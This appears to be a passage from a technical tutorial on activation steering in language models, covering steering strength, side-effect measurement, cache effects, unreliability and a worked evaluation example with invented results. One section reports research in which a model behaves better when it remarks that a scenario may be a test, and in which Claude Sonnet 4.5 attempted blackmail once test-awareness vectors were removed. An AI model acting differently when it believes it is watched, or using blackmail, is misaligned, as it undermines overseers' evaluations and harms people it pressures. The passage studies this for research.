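They also try a plain logit bias on words such as "Dear" and "sincerely". If it makes the replies just as formal, the steering vector isn't worth the extra access it requires. They then read the replies that stayed casual when steered at layer 14. If most of them answer complaints, and steering at layer 20 makes those replies formal, a simple rule that uses layer 20 for complaints and layer 14 for everything else may be enough, without a trained predictor.

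The final result for the chosen layer has to come from messages that weren't used to choose it, because when several layers are compared on the same messages, the best one's lead is usually partly due to luck.

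## Setting the steering strength and checking the generated text

Once the steering vector and layer are chosen, the remaining setting is the strength $\alpha$. The text hardly changes if $\alpha$ is too low and becomes incoherent if it is too high. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out what happens between these extremes for a simplified model and tested the predictions on eleven language models.

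### Why most tokens rise and then fall

The simplified model has no layers between the edit and the output projection and no final normalisation, and it has learned its training data perfectly. Its steering vector is the usual difference between two averages, one over contexts that express the concept and one over contexts that don't. Write $M(z)$ for the average log-probability of token $z$ in the first group of contexts minus its average in the second. Adding $\alpha v$ raises the token's logit by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a constant that all tokens share, so the steered probability is

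$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

The derivative of its logarithm shows when a token gains:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z')$$

A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the current average. As the strength grows, probability moves to tokens with high $M$, which raises the average. Each token starts to lose probability once the average rises above its $M$, so only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability.

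Suppose three tokens are possible, and the vector represents joy.

| Strength | "the" ($M = 0$) | "happy" ($M = 1$) | "joy" ($M = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a strength of about 2.25, then falls as "joy" becomes more likely. Their combined probability rises throughout, from 0.10 to almost 1, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the total probability of the target concept's tokens follows such an S-shaped curve, and that tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it. This leaves a useful range of strengths in which the concept is already likely but several words are still plausible. The position of this range depends on the starting probabilities,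 so it differs between prompts.

They also calculate the damage. For small strengths, the model's average loss rises by

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{context}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(M)\big]$$

where the variance is over the tokens the model considers likely in each context. This is the same half-variance that gave the cost of an edit to the final vector, because the loss of a perfect model rises by exactly the KL divergence between its old and new predictions. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. In the example, the variance is 0.118, so the formula gives a cost of 0.015 at strength 0.5, and the exact value is 0.018.

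A real transformer differs at high strengths because of its final normalisation. If the edit covers every position, the logits approach

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)$$

as $\alpha$ grows. The prompt does not appear in this expression. At extreme strengths, the model gives the same next-token distribution whatever the user wrote, and its loss levels off instead of rising forever.

### Testing the theory on real models

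Taimeskhanov and colleagues built vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. Each vector was the difference between two average hidden vectors, one over 500 generated texts that expressed the concept and one over 500 texts that the model wrote from an empty prompt. They usually added this vector at a middle layer, at every position of the prompt.

The predicted pattern appeared in all the models. As the steering strength increased, most of the tracked tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens included "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil, and "okay" and "yeah" for apathy. The theory was less accurate in predicting which tokens would dominate. These tokens had the highest $M$ when the edit was at the final layer, but generally not when it was at an intermediate layer, which is unsurprising because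 the theory leaves out the later layers.

To measure how often the concept appeared in whole answers, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge them. The curves of concept frequency against strength were mostly S-shaped, except at strengths where a full stop or a dash became the most likely token and the text degenerated. The loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and flattened at the extremes, as predicted.

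They suggest first finding the strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. They then search lower strengths for the one at which the text expresses the concept most often while the rise in loss stays under a chosen limit.

A value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing which token positions it applies to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the highest strengths its experiments used before the text became corrupted. For both a Gemma model and a Llama model, the limit was 3 when steering every token and 5 when steering all prompt tokens. When steering only the last prompt token, it was 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama.

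The length of the hidden vector matters too. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) shortened the written reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B with a steering vector as long as the hidden vector, several times longer than those in the previous section's formality example. The model could tolerate this partly because the software added the vector only at paragraph breaks. Someone who copies a published strength therefore also needs the layer, the positions and the length of the hidden vector.

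### The cost of an edit at an inner layer

The loss on web text measures damage after the fact. A formula can also estimate in advance how far an edit will move a prediction, and which direction would move it least. A small edit $\delta h$ at an inner layer changes the final vector by about $J\,\delta h$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the remaining layers. The cost of a change to the final vector is half its quadratic form with the Fisher information matrix $H$. Substituting one into the other gives

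$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,(J\,\delta h)^\top H\,(J\,\delta h) = \tfrac12\,\delta h^\top J^\top H J\,\delta h$$

*FishBack* uses this cost to choose the direction of the edit. Suppose a probe $\beta$ reads the concept from the final vector. The edit changes the probe's reading by $\beta \cdot J\,\delta h$, which equals $q \cdot \delta h$ with $q = J^\top\beta$. Write $G$ for $J^\top H J$. Among all edits that change the reading by a chosen amount $\rho$, the cheapest is

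$$\delta h = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{-1} q}\;G^{-1} q$$

In practice, the software adds a small multiple of the identity to $G$ so that the inverse exists.

Take $q = (1, 1)$ and let $G$ have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that a step along the first entry disturbs the prediction four times as much as an equal step along the second. To raise the reading by 1, a step along $q$ must be $(0.5, 0.5)$, which disturbs the prediction by 0.625. The formula gives $(0.2, 0.8)$, which raises the reading by the same amount but disturbs the prediction by only 0.4. Dual steering does the same at the final vector. FishBack extends this to earlier layers and, for a large change, takes many small steps, recomputing the direction along the way.

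The test changed verbs like "run" to the "runs" form, the "running" form or the past tense. In contexts from web text, each method had to raise the new form's share of the verb pairs' probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The study then compared the KL divergence over all tokens outside the verb pairs, using only cases where both methods had reached the same share. Each ratio below is the other method's median divergence relative to FishBack's, so a value above 1 favours FishBack. The percentage is the share of cases in which FishBack had the lower divergence.

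| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Activation addition from one pair | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| Same procedure without $G$ | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best other method for each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

FishBack lost about 31% of its comparisons with contrastive activation addition on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B. On Llama, the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.88 to 5.66, so the benefit in any one context is hard to predict. The third row is the most informative about the theory because it isolates the contribution of $G$.

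On the larger models, FishBack's advantage depended on the layer. On GPT-2 Small, it had the lowest divergence at all four layers tested, including the last. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter models cover only early and middle layers. At layer 24 of Llama and layer 27 of Qwen, about three quarters of the way up, FishBack's advantage over the version without $G$ was no longer significant. The study attributes this to $G$ being more even near the end of the network, which leaves less to gain from avoiding the directions that increase divergence most.

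The measure of side effects ignores probability that moves from one verb to another, such as from "runs" to "eats", because both belong to the pairs. The experiments also cover only single predictions. On the larger models, each prediction took a few hundred partial passes through the network, which is far too slow for generating an answer. Measuring how much a given edit disturbs a prediction doesn't require $J$ or $H$, since running the model once with the edit and once without it gives the exact divergence.

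### How far an edit reaches into the answer

A strength that looks safe on one prediction may not be safe over a whole answer, because an edit can affect later tokens through the key-value cache and through the token the sampler draws. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tried to trace both routes. While Llama 3.1 8B processed questions on debate topics, Morise added a steering vector at layer 16 at a single token. In the first condition, the model then received the next token of a prepared text, regardless of its own prediction. In the second, it received the token it had generated under the edit. Morise used autoencoder features to measure how close the hidden vectors came to those of the target kind of question.

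Within the same step, the effect remained visible in layers 20 to 31. At the next token, little of it seemed to be left, and the result was nearly the same for prepared and freely generated tokens. Morise concludes that a lasting effect requires adding the vector repeatedly.

However, the experiment can't rule out an effect through the cache. Morise read the next token's hidden vector at layer 16, where the edit was made. An edit there changes cached keys and values only in higher layers, so with a prepared text, the next token's vector at layer 16 is the same with or without the edit. A test of the cache has to look at a higher layer or at the output.

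The number-picking experiment by Huang and Liu looked at the output and did find an effect through the cache, although a small one.

Brief edits can have lasting effects. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, applied existing steering vectors over a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering that token alone often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer and harmed the model's general abilities less. It could also change the format of a final answer that followed a long stretch of reasoning.

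Zhu and Zhu prove that the cache could carry such an effect in principle. For one attention head, with all other vectors held fixed, adding the right vector to an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. But their tests on generated text don't separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the words already generated. An edit at the end of the prompt affects the opening of the answer, which can determine much of what follows, as the token "To" did for mathematics problems.

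Replaying a saved text separates steering effects that come through the cache from those that come through the generated words. The software feeds a steered answer back to the model twice, once with the original edit and once without it, and compares the predictions at later positions. Since both runs contain the same words, any difference comes through the cache. The software can then have the unsteered model continue from only the first few words of the steered answer. Any remaining steering effect comes from those words.

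Steering every token is riskier than making a single edit because the effects accumulate. The vector is added at each new token, which also attends to keys and values from earlier steered tokens. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* gives this accumulation as a reason to edit the cache only once.

### When steering only changes a word

Steering can affect later text through the tokens the model samples, which also makes experiments harder to interpret. A vector may seem to change a model's judgement when it only changes how likely the model is to write a certain word, and the model then continues from that word as it normally would.

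Suppose a model in a tempting situation writes "this may be a test" in 90% of runs and never misbehaves in those runs, but misbehaves in 20% of the others. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If a steering vector only reduces how often the remark appears, to 50% of runs, the overall rate rises to 10%.

The same doubt applies to the earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 began attempting blackmail after Gurnee and colleagues removed lens vectors for words such as "fake". Removing those vectors also makes the model less likely to write the words in its reasoning. The unedited model refrained from blackmail even when it didn't remark on the test, which suggests that the missing words don't fully explain the change, but the experiment doesn't show how much they contributed.

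One remedy is to give the steered and unsteered models the same written opening, with the remark in some runs and without it in others, and compare what they do next. Banning the suspected words in both models is less reliable. When Vitenko banned words of doubt such as "wait", the model in one example checked its work in Chinese instead.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. For each question, they measured how much steering changed the gap between the logits of the wanted and unwanted answers. On average, steering shifted the gap towards the wanted answer, but it made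 that answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

The average gain can be positive even when steering narrows the gap on many questions. If steering widens the gap by 3 on two thirds of the questions and narrows it by 3 on the rest, the average gain is 1.

Rewording the training examples did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing them, with and without instructions or sample answers. The resulting vectors performed about equally well, even though some pointed in very different directions (cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86). More data doesn't necessarily help either. Vectors computed from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples were almost identical, so noise in the average doesn't explain the remaining failures.

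The geometry of the training examples predicted reliability better. Steering worked best when the differences within individual pairs pointed in much the same direction as their average, and when the two classes of examples overlapped little along that direction. Checking both takes very little computation once the hidden vectors are saved. The three pairs in the previous section's example had differences of $(1, 0.2)$, $(0.8, -0.4)$ and $(1.2, 0.2)$. Their cosine similarities to the average are 0.98, 0.89 and 0.99, which would be a good sign.

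Braun (2025) extends this work in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis released more widely in 2026. Braun attributes the unreliability to a mismatch between method and model, since a steering vector shifts every prompt in the same direction, while the model may represent the behaviour in a way that no single direction fits. Both studies used one old model and multiple-choice questions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found the link between separation and steerability in several model families, and the link held after controlling for other explanations.

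This evidence compares different behaviours, so it does not settle the earlier disagreement over whether separation is a good guide to the best layer for a single behaviour.

### Recovery in mid-answer

A model can also return to the user's question while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and added an unrelated autoencoder feature at every token. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance. Llama 3.3 70B, steered towards body positions, began one explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

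Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses responses in which the model returned to the subject without comment. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering gave the model nothing to correct and strong steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

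Off-topic text alone is enough to make the model restart its answer, so restarting evidently doesn't require it to detect the added vector. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginnings of off-topic answers, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

Having relevant text to continue from explains about half of the improvement after a restart. Under continued steering, new text scored 8.7 for relevance when it had no on-topic text to build on and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage that the researchers had supplied. The model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. The rest of the improvement may come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the model.

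When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic, the share of responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. A similar instruction in a system prompt could therefore work against a deliberately added steering vector. Tests that score only the first sentence of an answer would miss the restart.

### How steering compares with prompting

A user can ask for the wanted behaviour in the prompt instead of adding a steering vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction changes the hidden vectors by running the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracting one set of vectors from the other. The instruction changed the vectors strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

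They therefore trained a steering method to imitate these changes. It calculates a separate strength for each token from the hidden vector $h$ at that position:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

Training fits $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered vectors match those a successful prompt produces. The table shows how strongly answers expressed three personality traits on average: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To compare the methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting.

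| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained, same strength everywhere, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained, strength varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The plain difference-in-means vector does far worse than the prompt when both produce equally coherent text. Varying the steering strength by token helps considerably when the method acts at a single layer, but a constant strength does about as well when it acts at every layer, perhaps because later layers redistribute the effect. The trained methods need a prompt that already works, since they learn from its results.

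Formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections, were harder to imitate with steering. Four models followed them 62–86% of the time with prompting alone and 55–66% of the time with the one-layer method using token-specific strengths. Combining the two raised this to 83–93%, but coherence fell by 0.2 to 6 points. Using both may therefore work better than using either alone.

In other comparisons, whether steering beats prompting depends on the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found prompting strongest on AxBench's topics, but its own steering method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models it tested. Morise steered Gemma 2 9B towards seven kinds of question and beat a written instruction on five of them. For questions about the scope of a claim, the best steering result was 93%, compared with 26% for the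 instruction. However, the steering scores are the best from many strengths tried on the same 200 topics, and there was no similar search over instructions.

### A test before use

The customer-service example from the previous section shows how to combine these checks. The team has a formality vector for layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B and has to choose a steering strength. As before, the results are invented.

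They first increase the strength until the replies break down, which gives an upper limit. They then choose three strengths below that limit, at which the added vector is 10%, 15% and 25% as long as the average hidden vector. Before seeing any results, they also decide that the share of replies with correct order details may fall by at most 3 percentage points. Vitenko similarly set a maximum loss of 2 points of accuracy in advance, and the shortened reasoning lost 0.8 points on school mathematics but 3.1 on a harder set.

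The first control runs the steering code at strength zero with the random numbers fixed. The model should write the same text as it does without the code, apart from rounding effects. If it doesn't, the code is changing something else. The second control adds several random vectors, each as long as the steering vector, at the same positions. This shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would produce.

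This second control is weaker than it looks because a random vector lies mostly outside the few directions that affect the prediction. In the FishBack measurements on 8-billion-parameter models, only a handful of the 4,096 directions had much influence. The team therefore also tests a vector for an unrelated concept, scaled until it changes the predictions as much as the formality vector does, measured by KL divergence.

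The team samples five replies to each of 200 new messages, at the temperature they will use in practice. Always taking the most likely token could hide a change that appears only when the sampler draws less likely ones. Because replies to the same message resemble each other, the team averages the five scores for each message and calculates the uncertainty from the 200 averages, not from the 1,000 individual scores.

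Finally, they score the target, the fluency and the side effects separately. AxBench combines its ratings with a harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 for concept, fluency and relevance give the same score, 1.2, as ratings of 1, 2 and 1. The first text expresses the concept strongly but reads badly, and the second does the reverse. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also points out that AxBench checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following.

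| Condition | Formal replies | Fluency (0–5) | Correct order details | Messages with less formal replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength zero | 40% | 4.8 | 96% | – |
| Random vectors, 15% | 41% | 4.8 | 95% | 24% |
| Unrelated concept, matched KL | 42% | 4.7 | 93% | 27% |
| Formality vector, 10% | 57% | 4.8 | 95% | 14% |
| Formality vector, 15% | 68% | 4.7 | 94% | 11% |
| Formality vector, 25% | 73% | 4.0 | 86% | 13% |
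| Written instruction | 75% | 4.8 | 95% | 6% |

The middle strength is the best one within the tolerance. The highest strength adds 5 points of formality, but 14% of its replies contain wrong order details. The last column has to be compared with the control rows, because sampling alone makes some messages less formal when they are generated a second time.

The team also reads a sample of complete replies, because automatic measures miss problems they weren't designed to count. For example, Vitenko counted doubtful paragraphs by searching for English words, but the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems. The team looks for restarts, changes of language and replies that are formal only because they all begin with "Dear". If the opening seems to account for most of the formality, they give the unsteered model the same first words and check whether the rest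 of the reply stays formal.

In this example, the written instruction does better than the vector on every measure. The team would use the instruction unless they can't change the prompt or combining it with the vector does better still. Testing the combination would add one row to the table.
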